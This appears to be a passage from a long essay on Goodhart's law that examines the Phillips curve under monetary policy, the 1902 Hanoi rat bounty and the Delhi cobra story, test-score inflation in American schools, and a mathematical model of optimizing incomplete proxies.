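Policy could have hidden the curve while the curve also became flatter. In *Did Monetary Policy Kill the Phillips Curve?*, Bergholt, Furlanetto and Vaccaro-Grange (2024) tried to separate the two explanations. They used a statistical model to divide movements in US inflation and output into those caused by demand shocks, which at first push both in the same direction, and those caused by supply shocks, which push them in opposite directions. If the Phillips curve had flattened, the slope for demand shocks should have fallen. If the Fed had become stricter about inflation, the slope for supply shocks should have moved towards zero, as −λ/κ does when λ falls.

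Between 1968–94 and 1995–2019, the slope for demand shocks hardly changed, from 0.56 to 0.53, while the slope for supply shocks went from −0.41 to −0.09. The way Bergholt and colleagues defined the shocks more or less determines the signs of the slopes, but not their changes over time, which favour the policy explanation. The result for demand shocks is less secure. When they added professional forecasters' expectations of inflation to the model, that slope fell from 0.56 to 0.39, and when they used households' expectations, it rose.

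They also think McLeay and Tenreyro's model of a perfect central bank goes too far. Under perfect policy, the raw relationship between inflation and the output gap should be negative, but in their data it is positive in both periods, at 0.26 and then 0.12. The Greenspan figure in the table has the negative sign that perfect policy would produce, but it comes from different measures of inflation and spare capacity. The Fed probably weakened the observed relationship more than it reversed it.

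Other researchers find that the curve did flatten. Marco Del Negro and colleagues studied how inflation responds to disruptions in credit markets and estimated a slope of about zero after 1990. Furlanetto and Lepetit reviewed these studies and conclude that the typical estimate of the slope is half as large after 1990 as before, though this is very uncertain, and that raw data greatly exaggerate the decline. Their conclusion seems fair, and it allows for both explanations.

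### The inflation of 2021 to 2025

Inflation in the euro area reached 10.6% in October 2022, about six times its average over the previous two decades. Neri, Conflitti and Lin (2026), in *The awakening of inflation and the return of the Phillips curve*, find that the Phillips curve there was nearly flat between 2009 and 2021 and became much steeper for a time from 2022. They attribute this to firms changing their prices more often, which makes inflation respond faster to demand. The share of prices that changed each month was about 7.8% in the years before March 2022, 11.9% over the next 14 months and 8.6% after that.

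The simplest version of this evidence is weak. Unemployment stayed close to its normal level while energy costs pushed inflation up, so a regression can produce a steep slope that reflects energy costs rather than unemployment. But Neri and colleagues also find that interest rate increases reduced inflation more, and raised unemployment less, when energy inflation was high. Andrea Cerrato and Giulia Gitti found that the slope of the Phillips curve in American metropolitan areas roughly tripled from its pre-pandemic level between March 2021 and August 2022.

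These results count against the view that the curve no longer existed, but they give less support to the theory that policy had been hiding it. A lapse in inflation control would make the curve easier to see in national figures but should affect comparisons between cities much less, so the American result looks like a change in the curve itself.

Storm (2023) is harsher, arguing in *The Art of Paradigm Maintenance* that output gaps and the Phillips curve gave no timely warning of the surge. This is a reasonable complaint about forecasting, but it does not show that demand has no effect on inflation, because the curve could never predict cost shocks.

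### The older story about expectations

Economists already had an account of how mistaken policy destroyed the Phillips curve. In the 1960s, American policymakers treated the curve as a lasting trade-off, believing they could keep unemployment lower by accepting somewhat higher inflation. People then came to expect the inflation, and the trade-off worsened.

Suppose again that κ is 0.5, and that the government holds output 2% above its sustainable level. In the first year people expect no inflation and get 1%. If they expect 1% the next year and build it into wages and prices, inflation will be 2%, and the year after that 3%. When the government lets output return to its sustainable level, inflation stays at 3% because people now expect it, and the old link between output and inflation has gone. This was one of the examples in Lucas's critique.

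McLeay and Tenreyro contrast their explanation with this one. In their simplest case, expectations never change, and the relationship disappears from the data because the bank understands it and uses it correctly. Several Fed officials have favoured a third explanation, which also credits good policy but holds that it flattened the curve through expectations, by convincing people that inflation would stay low.

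The 1960s episode fits the narrow reading of Goodhart's law. Policymakers used a statistical relationship that had held until then to get something else they wanted, and that made the relationship fail. Nobody gamed anything, since workers who asked for larger pay rises were only trying to keep up with rising prices.

### Goodhart's wording and Strathern's

Goodhart's original sentence seems to cover the successful case too, because a statistical regularity collapsed once the bank put pressure on it for purposes of control. McLeay and Tenreyro say the point is "perhaps also a specific example of Goodhart's law". Strathern's wording does not cover it, because inflation became a target but remained a good measure of inflation.

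This case meets every condition of the narrow reading, because the bank uses output to steer inflation, the two are separate things, and the correlation between them disappears because of that use. But the narrow reading is an account of failures, and here nothing has failed. The bank needs output to affect inflation, which it still does, but doesn't need the two to be correlated in the records. In the 1960s case, the effect policymakers were counting on, a lasting gain in output, disappeared. It seems sensible to count only the 1960s case as Goodhart's law, even though Goodhart's sentence, taken literally, includes both.

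Mixing them up could lead to bad policy. In the worked example, an adviser who believed the slope of −0.5 would recommend a boom to bring inflation down. A more realistic danger is that the bank sees a flat line, decides that reducing inflation would require a large loss of output, and tolerates too much inflation. To avoid this, the bank has to find variation that its own policy has not cancelled, as the comparison of cities does. Changing the target or looking for cheats would not help. Michael Woodford made the related point in 1994 that an indicator may predict inflation badly simply because the bank already responds to it properly.

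### Targets that nearly coincide with the goal

*Goodhart as epistemologist* notes that central banks have largely given up intermediate targets such as the money supply and now target inflation itself. Because this target nearly coincides with the goal, the two can't diverge much, but some problems remain.

Suppose a smallpox campaign sends most of its vaccinators to the districts with the most cases. Districts with more vaccination will then also have more smallpox, and a careless reader might blame the vaccine. The case count is still the right target, except that officers who get a bonus for reporting no cases might hide them, as noted earlier. Independent searchers would reduce that risk.

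Inflation targeting has some of this protection. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles the consumer price index, so the Fed cannot improve the figure by changing how inflation is measured. A government can still hold the index down with price controls, as President Nixon did in the early 1970s, and the index then understates the pressure on prices.

An accurate target can also leave out part of the goal. In the worked example, a bank that cared only about inflation would respond to the oil shock by holding output 4% below its sustainable level. It would hit its target exactly, but the loss by the original standard would be 4, the same as if it had done nothing. This counts as Goodhart's law on the broad reading, because the bank optimised an incomplete measure and the result fell short, but not on the narrow reading, because inflation was never a measure of output.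 Many central banks guard against this problem by including employment in their remits.

A central bank that targets inflation directly still has to rely on statistical relationships. A change in interest rates has its largest effect on inflation after about two years, so the bank has to set rates based on a forecast. To make one, it needs an estimate of how output affects inflation, which becomes harder to get from national data the better the bank controls inflation.

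## The Hanoi rat bounty, where people produced the thing being counted

In 1902 the French administration in Hanoi paid for dead rats, and some people began to breed rats for the money. They manipulated the measure on purpose, which nobody had done in the British and American cases. This is probably what most people now imagine when they hear of Goodhart's law. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) opens with Hanoi as an example of the law.

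The historian Michael Vann came across the episode in a French colonial archive in 1995. France had been rebuilding Hanoi since the 1880s and had given the French quarter modern sewers. Brown rats, which seem to have arrived on ships and trains from China, thrived in the sewers, and residents reported rats climbing out of their toilets. Plague was spreading from southern China, and in 1898 the French researcher Paul-Louis Simond had identified the role of rats and their fleas in spreading it. The administration therefore decided to kill the rats.

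According to Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, which reports a talk by Vann, the administration first hired squads of Vietnamese rat-catchers and later offered anyone 1 cent a rat. Vann told Gilbert (2018), in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, that officials asked for only the tails because they did not want thousands of dead rats at city hall. About three months later, officials found live rats without tails just outside the city. They then discovered rat farms in suburban villages and a trade that brought rats to Hanoi from all over northern Vietnam.

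### What the records support

Vann described the original file to Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, a 2020 interview that shares its title with Vann's book. The file held about a hundred identical forms from April to July 1902, listing the rats killed each day in two districts. The counts started at a few hundred and rose to 7,442 on 19 May and 20,114 on 12 June, figures Vann read out on the radio programme Freakonomics in 2012. They later fell to a few thousand, then a few dozen, and the last form recorded none. The file contained no explanation for any of this, and Vann pieced the story together from other archives, memoirs and medical records.

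The rising counts may not be the work of tail-cutters and breeders. In the Freakonomics and Saigoneer versions, hired catchers set the record of 12 June before the public bounty began. If that is right, much of the surviving data comes from before the cheating and cannot show its effect. In the version in Franceschini's interview, the bounty started in April, so officials would have found the farms in about July, when the counts fell to nothing. Cancelling the bounty would explain the fall, but so might a strike by sewer workers, which Vann also mentions.

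None of these accounts gives a count of living rats, and Vann told Franceschini that even the count of dead ones was "really a best guess". He told Saigoneer that the French were furious to have spent so much money increasing the number of rats. This is decent evidence of what officials believed, but not of how many rats there were.

John and colleagues add that when the programme ended, people set their worthless rats free and the rat population surged. Vann does not mention this to Franceschini, Gilbert or Saigoneer. The better-known story about cobras ends the same way, and this detail may have come from it.

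### The Delhi cobras

In the cobra story, a British official in Delhi offers a bounty for dead cobras, and residents start farming them. When the official finds out, he cancels the bounty, so the farmers release their snakes and Delhi has more cobras than before. In a 2001 book, the German economist Horst Siebert named the "cobra effect" after the story. The finance professor Vikas Mehrotra later told it as fact on Freakonomics.

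The best available check on the cobra story is *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, by the Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian conservation group. The group searched newspapers and government records and found no contemporary documentation of a cobra farm and no record of a prosecution. It has an interest in the reputation of snakes, and because its detailed evidence comes from Madras, Bombay and Bengal, it cannot rule out a farm in Delhi. But anyone who tells the story as history should have a source, and nobody seems to have produced one.

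The Madras Presidency, in British India, did pay bounties for snakes. In 1872 it began offering 2 annas (an eighth of a rupee) for each venomous snake. People brought in 74 snakes in March 1872 and 425,057 in March 1873. The government paid for more than 1.25 million over the year, then halved the reward and restricted it to cobras. A London newspaper reported an allegation that people were breeding cobras, but doubted it because there was so much wild land that hunters could hardly run out of snakes.

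Even if every snake was wild, the snake count was a poor guide to deaths from snakebite. Recorded deaths in Madras rose from 1,033 in 1871/72 to 2,094 in 1872/73, according to the British Library's *Destruction of Venomous Snakes in India* (2012). One would not expect such a rise with 1.25 million snakes killed, but it doesn't show that the bounty caused deaths, since officials may have recorded more of them.

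Edward Nicholson, a doctor, tested a cobra reward in Bangalore in 1873. When the reward was 8 annas a cobra, villagers brought in bags of up to 20 at a time, and when it was 3 annas they brought far fewer. Nicholson concluded that a low reward would not noticeably reduce the number of cobras, while a high one would lead people to fetch cobras from far away and keep them alive until they could sell them. By 1877 the Bombay government was arguing that higher rewards might encourage breeding, but it cited no case of this.

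Ten years later that government asked the Bombay Natural History Society whether the rumours were true. The society published its reply as *Snake-Breeding for the Government Reward*. It called breeding "highly improbable", partly because the society's secretary had never heard of cobras breeding in confinement. He suspected that the rumours came from people who found snake eggs and kept them until they hatched, to see whether the young were venomous and would earn a reward. He thought the government should encourage this. Those snakes would otherwise have hatched in the wild, so the practice only looks like farming.

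The rumour lasted anyway. Hansard (1907), the record of the British Parliament, reports an MP's claim that snake charmers bred snakes for the reward. The minister did not address the claim, but replied that such rewards usually cost no more than £200 a year in all of India.

### Easy rats, cut tails and farmed rats

Even an honest count of dead rats would not have told the French much about how many were still alive. Saigoneer gives 35 to 70 young a year for each pair of rats. At that rate, a population of 200,000, half of them female, would produce at least 3.5 million young a year, or about 9,600 a day. If all of them survived, hunters could kill 9,600 rats a day, a typical figure for that summer, without shrinking the population. Many young rats die, so fewer kills would be needed to keep the population steady, but officials could not tell from the kills alone whether it was falling.

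Hunters can make such a count less informative without cheating. Someone who earns the same for every rat will prefer one in a yard to one in a sewer. Each tail still represents a dead rat, but the count is a poorer measure of progress in the sewers under the French quarter. These kills still help, but less than the count suggests. The trade in rats from the rest of the region was an extreme form of this, and riskier if the traders brought live animals into a city that feared plague.

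When a catcher cuts off a rat's tail and lets the rat go, the tail is counted as a kill that didn't happen. The city has as many rats as it would have had without a bounty, so the harm is that officials wrongly think they have paid for dead rats. The usual explanation is that catchers wanted the rats to breed and supply more tails. This is a little odd for a hunter working alone, since a freed rat has no tail left to sell and anybody can catch its young. It makes more sense for somebody who controls the offspring, and in Franceschini's interview Vann describes the cutting, releasing and farming as one practice.

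When people farm rats, a higher tail count can mean more live rats instead of fewer, because a farmer with more rats delivers more tails. Rats in a village cage do not infest the sewers, so if they stay there the main loss is the money. The city ends up with more rats only if they escape or somebody frees them. The story's poorly supported ending therefore matters, because it turns an expensive failure into a scheme that left the city with more rats.

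In 2007 the US Army base at Fort Benning, Georgia, began paying hunters $40 for each wild pig's tail. Unlike Hanoi, it had an independent estimate of the living animals. Robert Holtfreter, a researcher tracking the pigs, estimated that there were about 1,000 at the start. Hunters reported killing more than that in a year and a half, yet Holtfreter found that the population was growing. Some hunters claimed implausible numbers of kills in places Holtfreter knew well, and a local meat processor told Freakonomics that people had asked for tails from slaughtered pigs.

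But few people at Fort Benning thought the cheating was widespread. A drought was ending, and the base was giving hunters buckets of cafeteria leftovers as bait, which fed many more pigs than the hunters shot. Without Holtfreter's data, the base would have known only that the number of tails was rising. If it had had just that number and his estimate, it might have blamed cheating for an increase caused mostly by the rain and the bait.

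### The cause that officials ignored

Manheim and Garrabrant classify such cases as adversarial, a type they divide by whether the regulator offers a reward. Even without a reward, an agent who knows how the regulator will use a measure can exploit it. For example, a Hanoi landlord who knew that catchers went wherever the last count was highest could have left dead rats outside his house to attract the catchers.

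When the regulator does offer a reward, Manheim and Garrabrant call the result a *cobra effect*, although they describe the Indian story as only "supposed". The reward changes what the agent wants, which they write as

*G*ₐ′ = *G*ₐ + *M*

where *G*ₐ is what the agent wanted before, *M* is the regulator's measure and *G*ₐ′ is what the agent wants now. The agent then looks for ways to raise *M* and finds a cause *Y* that the regulator had not observed, or had taken to be constant. In Hanoi, *M* was the number of tails, and officials assumed that tails came only from killing the city's rats. *Y* was every other source of tails, and it stayed close to zero until somebody paid for them.

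In the model's *normal* cobra effect, the agent changes *Y*, as the tail-cutters and farmers did. In the *non-causal* kind, the agent only chooses among what already exists, like a hunter who goes after easy rats. The model explains why the count stops being informative, but not why the city would end up with more rats, because *Y* affects only the measure. It could explain such an increase only if *Y* also affected the goal, as it does when farmed rats escape.

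The model also doesn't specify when people will do *Y*, which depends on its cost. Suppose catching a wild rat takes 0.4 cents' worth of effort and raising one costs 0.7 cents. At 1 cent a tail, hunting earns 0.6 cents and farming earns 0.3, so people hunt. As the easy rats disappear, the cost of catching one rises to 0.9 cents. Hunting now earns only 0.1 cents, so people switch to farming, and any bounty that covers the cost of hunting also covers the cost of farming. The bounty therefore works until wild rats become scarce, after which it pays for farmed ones.

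These figures are invented, but they help explain why rat farms are easier to believe in than cobra farms. Rats breed fast, while Sir Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical adviser on India, argued in 1891 that venomous snakes mature too slowly for breeding them to be profitable. The figures also suggest that officials should stop paying the bounty when wild animals become hard to find, though by then they may be too pleased with the scheme to end it.

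### Perverse incentives

Economists call a reward that encourages people to defeat its purpose a *perverse incentive*. The management scholar Steven Kerr gave the classic account in a 1975 paper, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Universities, for example, hope that professors will teach well but reward them mostly for research. Kerr also noted that American soldiers in the Second World War generally went home when they had won, while those in Vietnam went home after a fixed tour of duty, whether or not the war was going well. The soldiers in Vietnam therefore had less personal reason to take risks to win.

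In these examples, the reward was for the wrong thing from the beginning, so no relationship between measure and goal had to break down. Nobody thought that a professor's publications measured teaching quality, or that finishing a tour measured progress in the war. Anyone who asked what the rewards encouraged could have predicted the result. Kerr's folly therefore belongs under the broad reading of Goodhart's law at most, and some of it may not involve a measure of the goal at all.

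Manheim gives an example that is both a perverse incentive and a case of Goodhart's law on the narrow reading. A teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of the grade will depend on the number of questions they ask. Students then ask pointless questions, which get in the way of learning. The example fits the narrow reading because asking questions was a sign of learning until the teacher rewarded it.

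The Hanoi administration made the mistake Kerr described, because it paid for dead rats while hoping for sewers free of rats. Nicholson had seen the same danger with cobras 29 years earlier. The bounty is also an example of Goodhart's law on the narrow reading, since a rat's tail was normally good evidence of a dead rat and stopped being so because the administration paid for tails. Requiring whole bodies would have fixed this second problem, though they would have made city hall smell. People could still have farmed rats and killed them for the bounty.

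Gaming is therefore best treated as one way a measure can fail, not as the core of the law. The British money equation broke down without gaming, and a reward can encourage the wrong behavior without breaking any relationship that used to hold.

### Deliberate misunderstanding

In a reply published with John and colleagues' article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Tomer Ullman and Sophie Bridgers argue that much gaming is deliberate misunderstanding, in which people know what a request means but act on another reading that suits them better. For example, a teenager told to be in bed by ten might lie there looking at a phone until one, knowing that the parents meant sleep.

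This describes the tail-cutters well, since nobody in Hanoi can have thought the French wanted tails for their own sake. It fits the hunter of easy rats badly, because killing a rat in a yard is a sincere response to an offer to pay for rats. It doesn't quite fit the rat farmers either. They worked just outside the city limits, where, as Vann told Freakonomics, a lot of shady business went on. The teenager can at least claim to have obeyed, but hiding a farm depends on not being caught, which looks more like ordinary fraud.

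John and colleagues already answer part of the objection in their article. They put "gamed" in quotation marks when writing about such schemes because the people involved can also be described as responding rationally to incentives, and they hold that a proxy can fail even when nobody intends it to. They are right that a tail from a live rat misleads the officials whatever its seller was thinking.

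But the remedy does depend on what the seller understands. Someone who has misread a rule will stop once it is explained, while someone exploiting its wording will look for a gap in the next version. A rule that rats must come from inside Hanoi might stop a person who wants to follow the letter of the offer, but a rat farmer would lie about where the rats came from. To stop the farmer, officials would have to carry out inspections or end the bounty.

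The evidence about motives in Hanoi is thin, because most of the records are French. Vann presents the episode as the powerless outsmarting the powerful, and some of the farmers may have seen it that way, but the money would be enough to explain what they did.

### Whether the count was the problem

Another reply attributes the campaign's failure to its impossible goal, not to the counting of dead rats. It argues that the French were trying to build an ideal France in Asia, and that their sewers were a perfect home for rats in a tropical climate. On this view, the Vietnamese gamed the scheme to keep everyone happy under absurd demands. The reply cites an experiment in which people misreported a coin toss to earn undeserved money when they saw the instructions as an arbitrary imposition, but not when the instructions were clear and the procedure fair.

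This argument has some merit. Even a perfect count of dead rats would not have made the sewers less attractive to rats, and people who had no say in the scheme had little reason to respect its intent. But the measure was still flawed even if the goal was impossible, because officials could not use tails from living rats to find out whether they were failing. The idea that gaming kept everyone happy is also hard to reconcile with Vann's account of how angry the French were when they found out.

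John and colleagues treat reducing a rat population as an example of an explicit and simple goal. That seems too simple for Hanoi, because the French wanted fewer rats mainly to prevent plague. After the hunt failed, they quarantined the sick, burned their belongings and often their homes, and seized the bodies of the dead. Vann thinks these measures helped weaken the epidemic, but they enraged the Vietnamese, who could not properly honour relatives whose bodies the authorities had taken, and who noticed that French houses were not burned.

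## School test scores, where gaming and poor measurement mix

The officials in Hanoi had no count of living rats to compare with the number of tails they collected. Researchers who study American schools can often compare scores with those from a second test that nobody gains much by manipulating. In Texas, they could also follow pupils into adult life to see how the pressure to raise scores had affected them.

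American states have raised the stakes on school tests since the 1970s, when many made pupils pass one to graduate from high school. In the 1990s states such as Kentucky and Texas began rewarding and punishing schools by their pupils' scores, and in 2002 the federal No Child Left Behind Act spread similar systems across the country. The measure is the score, and the goal is what pupils know and can do.

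### Four ways to raise a score

Schools under this pressure can respond in many ways, which Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, sorts by their effect on scores. Leaving out some detail, there are four:

- *More learning*: teachers spend more time teaching, work harder or find better methods.
- *Reallocation*: they move effort from material the test leaves out to material it covers.
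- *Coaching*: they drill pupils in incidental features of the test, such as the format of its questions.
- *Cheating*: they give pupils the answers or change them afterwards.

Reallocation is the least obvious of these. Suppose a maths course covers 100 skills and the test samples 20 of them. A pupil who knows 60 of the 100 will get about 12 of the 20 right, so the score of 60% is a fair estimate. If the teacher works out which 20 will be tested and concentrates on those, the pupil may end the year knowing all 20 but only 40 of the other 80. The pupil then scores 100% and really knows the skills tested, but still knows only 60 of the 100.

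This only works if teachers can predict the test, and often they can. Koretz reports that New York's eighth-grade maths test included questions about angles formed by parallel lines six times in four years. It never covered another item on the official curriculum, the idea that the same numerical information can take the form of arithmetic, algebra or a graph.

Coaching, by contrast, makes the score misleading even about the skills on the test. One preparation book for the Massachusetts tests advised pupils to memorise the most common whole-number solutions to Pythagoras's theorem, such as 3:4:5. A pupil who does this can answer many questions about right-angled triangles without understanding the theorem, but won't be able to find the longest side when the other two are 4 and 6.

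### Kentucky's two tests

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a federal test that a sample of pupils in each state takes, and nobody's job depends on the results. If children have really become better readers, their scores should rise on NAEP as well as on the state's own test.

Kentucky was an unusually good place to make this comparison because its legislature had ordered the state test to follow NAEP's frameworks. Two years after the new system began, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test had risen by about three quarters of a standard deviation, enough to move an average pupil past roughly 27% of other pupils. Reading scores on NAEP had not risen, and Education Week (2008) describes them as sliding slightly. After three years, maths gains on the state test were about four times those on NAEP.

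Kentucky's teachers credited the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills, according to a survey reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996).

A gap between two tests does not prove that scores are inflated, because results on tests of the same subject can differ for other reasons. In the 1970s, when little depended on either result, Iowa pupils' scores fell nearly twice as fast on one standard test as on another that the same year groups took a year later. But Kentucky had designed its test to match NAEP, so differences in content can hardly explain a gap as large as the one between its results on those two tests.

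Pressure to raise scores can inflate them even without money or formal sanctions. The first study of score inflation, a 1991 experiment by Koretz and others, took place in a district where teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores but faced no sanctions of the modern kind. Four years after the district changed tests, its third-grade maths scores were too high by about half a school year.

More recent inflation looks much smaller on average. The best current estimate comes from *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), which compared two-year changes in grade 4 and 8 reading and maths scores on state tests and NAEP between 2009 and 2024. State scores grew faster than NAEP scores by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years, a fifteenth of the gap in Kentucky reading. Over a decade, that would still add up to a quarter of a standard deviation if a state kept the same test. The study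 does not separate the possible causes, which include coaching, cheating and differences in what the tests cover.

It also found that the two sets of changes were closely related, with an estimated correlation between 0.74 and 0.83. NAEP tests only about 1,750 pupils per state in each grade and subject, so its figures are noisy. In some cases, statistically corrected state scores estimated the true NAEP trend better than the observed NAEP scores did. A measure under pressure can therefore be biased and still be useful. Part of the correction subtracts the average bias, much as the lender in Hennessy and Goodhart's model subtracts a point from every applicant. But an average correction can't show which schools inflated their scores, and Koretz reports that inflation varies systematically from school to school.

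### Altered answers in Chicago

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) investigated how often school staff cheat, using the individual answers of Chicago pupils in grades 3 to 7 on a standardized test between 1993 and 2000. They looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and then barely grew, or fell, the next, as would happen if the pupils had never learned what their answer sheets showed. They also looked for strange answers, such as identical blocks of answers across a class, or pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

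Either sign can appear by chance, but an honest class should rarely show both. Suppose that, without cheating, 10% of 1,000 classes would show the score pattern, 5% would show strange answers, and the two would be unrelated. About 5 classes should then show both. If 45 do, cheating probably explains about 40 of them.

Jacob and Levitt used a more careful version of this calculation and found serious cheating in 4 to 5% of classes, or about 200 a year. The true figure is probably higher, because their method would miss a teacher who only allowed extra time. It also missed many of the moderate cases when they tested it on answer sheets they had altered themselves.

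The method does not seem to pick out teachers who had simply taught one topic very thoroughly. The suspicious answers were no more likely to cluster in a single topic than answers in other classes. Pupils in the flagged classes also lost most of their gains the following year, while classes with equally large gains and normal answers kept most of theirs.

In 1996 Chicago began putting schools with low reading scores on probation and requiring pupils in certain grades to reach a minimum score to move up. Jacob and Levitt found that cheating then rose sharply in classes with many low-achieving pupils but not in the others. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a dissenting paper on score inflation, attributes the inflation to lax test security, whatever the stakes. Security surely matters, and Jacob and Levitt also found less cheating in mixed-grade classes, where anyone cheating has to deal with two different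 exams. But lax security alone does not easily explain why cheating rose mainly in the classes at risk under the new rules.

Cheating on this scale would not produce anything like the Kentucky figures. If cheating raised scores by one standard deviation in 5% of classes, the overall average would rise by only 0.05 standard deviations.

### Texas pupils at 25

An inflated score shows that a measure has become less reliable, but not that pupils are worse off. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, Deming, Cohodes and colleagues (2016) tested whether pupils were worse off by linking Texas school records from the 1990s to later college and earnings records.

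Texas rated its high schools mainly by the share of pupils who passed exams in the tenth grade, at about age 16. To avoid the rating "Low-Performing", a school needed a pass rate of at least 25% in 1995, rising by 5 points a year to 50% in 2000. A school with a pass rate of 37% therefore met the requirement in 1995 but fell short by 1998. Deming and colleagues compared pupils from the same school whose year groups faced different amounts of pressure. They did the same for better schools that had a chance of being rated "Recognized", which required a pass rate of 70 to 80%.

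The largest effects were on pupils who had already failed an exam in the eighth grade:

| Outcome for these pupils | School at risk of "Low-Performing" | School with a chance of "Recognized" |
|---|---|---|
| Passed tenth-grade maths on time | +4.7 points | no clear effect |
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Annual earnings at 25 | +$298 | −$748 |
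| Newly placed in special education | −0.3 points | +2.4 points |

Pupils like these earned about $14,000 a year on average at 25, so the gain was about 2% and the loss about 5%.

The last row of the table probably explains the difference. Special-education pupils could take the exam, but their scores did not count towards the school's rating. A school with a chance of "Recognized" was typically small and had few weak pupils, so it could improve its rating by reclassifying a handful of them as special-education pupils. This is another way to raise a score, by changing whose results count. The low scorers in these schools went on to complete less maths.

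A school at risk of a "Low-Performing" rating was typically larger, and nearly half its pupils had failed eighth-grade maths. It could not reclassify that many pupils, so it had to teach them. They completed more maths courses, including some well beyond the level of the exam, and these extra courses statistically account for nearly all of the gain in degrees and earnings.

Scores on the Texas test meanwhile overstated progress. The pass rate in eighth-grade maths rose from about 58% to 91% over six years, and Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes a finding that Texas pupils improved substantially more on the state test than on NAEP during the 1990s. So pressure to raise a score can help some pupils even while the score becomes less reliable. But Deming and colleagues compare more and less pressure within one system, so their results can't show whether Texas would have been better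 off without that system.

### Whether the test was wrong to begin with

In *goodhart as epistemologist*, Davies argues that "teaching to the test" ought to be called "not testing for the outcomes you want". On this view, teachers are doing what the test rewards, and whoever chose the test is at fault. If that is right, the failure is mismeasurement, which pressure to raise scores exposes but does not cause.

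Poor measurement explains some of what goes wrong with school test scores. Koretz (2008) points out in *A Measured Approach* that standardised tests do not measure motivation, curiosity or creativity, and that most testing systems cover only some subjects. If a state wants curious children but pays for maths scores, its measure was incomplete before the state attached money to it.

But Kentucky wanted children who could read, and it tested reading. In the example of the 100 skills, the score of 60% was accurate before the teacher began to aim at the test, so there was no existing gap between the score and the students' skills for the pressure to expose. Teachers could predict the test, but this weakness did little harm until somebody had a reason to exploit it.

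E. F. Lindquist, a pioneer of standardised tests, warned in 1951 that the continued use of a test would itself weaken the correlation between its scores and whatever they were meant to indicate. In the current standard reference work, Ho and Polikoff (*Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, 2025) hold that evidence of a test's validity from low-stakes conditions is not enough to justify using it for accountability. Koretz also cites a 2014 study in which scores rose most on the material that had carried the most weight in earlier years' tests. This is what one would expect if teachers were responding to the test, and an incomplete test would not produce the pattern by itself.

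Davies could correctly reply that 20 skills are only a proxy for 100, and that a regularity connecting the two collapsed under pressure. This makes reallocation a clear case of Goodhart's law on the narrow reading. Still, a state can't follow the advice to "test for the outcomes you want", because nobody can test all 100 skills. Koretz suggests varying the content and style of the questions so that teachers can't tell which 20 skills will come up. But less similar tests are harder to compare from year to year, and parents and teachers protest when a high-stakes test is unpredictable.

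Making the maths questions less predictable will not help a state that cares about curiosity. It needs some other evidence of curiosity, or lower stakes on the maths test. None of these changes would stop a teacher from altering students' answers, since people can falsify the results of even a perfect test.

### When the measure leaves something out

In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published a mathematical model of incomplete measures. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) explains the model and revises its main claim.

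The model describes the world by a list of features, such as how much pupils know of each subject. The goal, or *true utility*, depends on all of them, but the proxy depends on only some. Because resources are limited, beyond some point raising one feature means lowering another. Maximizing the proxy therefore drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, since moving any remaining effort from an omitted feature to a measured one would raise the proxy further.

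Neth illustrates this with two features, *x* and *y*. They could be happiness and beauty, as Neth suggests, or tested and untested learning. True utility is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x* alone, neither can fall below 0, and the limit on resources is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of a feature takes twice the resources of the one before, so an even balance gives the highest total, about 6.64 at *x* = *y* ≈ 3.32. Someone who maximises *x* instead will cut *y* to 0. That leaves 2ˣ = 19, so *x* and the total are both about 4.25.

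Whether this does harm depends on the starting point. Starting from (3, 3), the total falls from 6 to 4.25, but starting from (2, 2), it rises from 4 to 4.25, even though the measure is equally incomplete and the final state is the same in both cases.

At (2, 2) there are enough unused resources for *x* to rise to 4 while *y* stays at 2, which brings the total from 4 to 6. Raising *x* from 4 to its maximum of 4.25 then reduces *y* from 2 to 0, and the total drops to 4.25. Maximising *x* is better than staying at (2, 2), but stopping at *x* = 4 is much better than either.

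Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argued that optimizing a proxy eventually does harm under a condition called *Compactness*, which means, roughly, that nobody can keep trading one feature for another forever without running out of resources or making things worse. Neth objects that the result guarantees harm only if some omitted feature can fall far enough. In the example, *y* stops at 0, so someone starting from (2, 2) ends up ahead. Neth also objects that Compactness rules out any goal for which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can fail for such goals too.

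Neth proposes two conditions in its place. *Minimal Balance* holds if at least one omitted feature is above its minimum in the best achievable state. Maximising the proxy then cannot lead to the best state. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and any achievable state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than they were. Minimal Balance holds throughout the example. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2), because the total can reach 4.25 with *y* at 0, which is less than the total of 6 at (3, 3) but more than the total of 4 at (2, 2).

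The Texas results look a little like this, since pressure helped weak pupils in struggling schools and hurt them in better ones. But in the model the list of measured features is fixed, whereas the better Texas schools moved pupils from the measured group to the unmeasured one. Neth acknowledges that the model leaves out strategic behaviour and that its results describe only the long run.

On the broad reading, the example counts as Goodhart's law from either starting point, because the total ends up well short of 6.64. On the narrow reading, it depends on the relationship people had previously seen between *x* and *y*. If schools had always kept the two equal, an inspector could have estimated the total accurately by doubling *x*. Once schools maximise *x*, doubling it gives 8.5, but the actual total is 4.25. If *x* and *y* had never moved together, *x* was a poor guide from the start, and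 there was no relationship to collapse.

Neth considers it a plausible remedy in public policy to optimize for the proxy only while things seem to be improving overall, then stop and look for a better proxy. Schools can get part of the necessary warning from a second, low-stakes test. But Koretz notes that policymakers usually have no incentive to make it possible to compare results on the two tests.

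### Wanting the score itself

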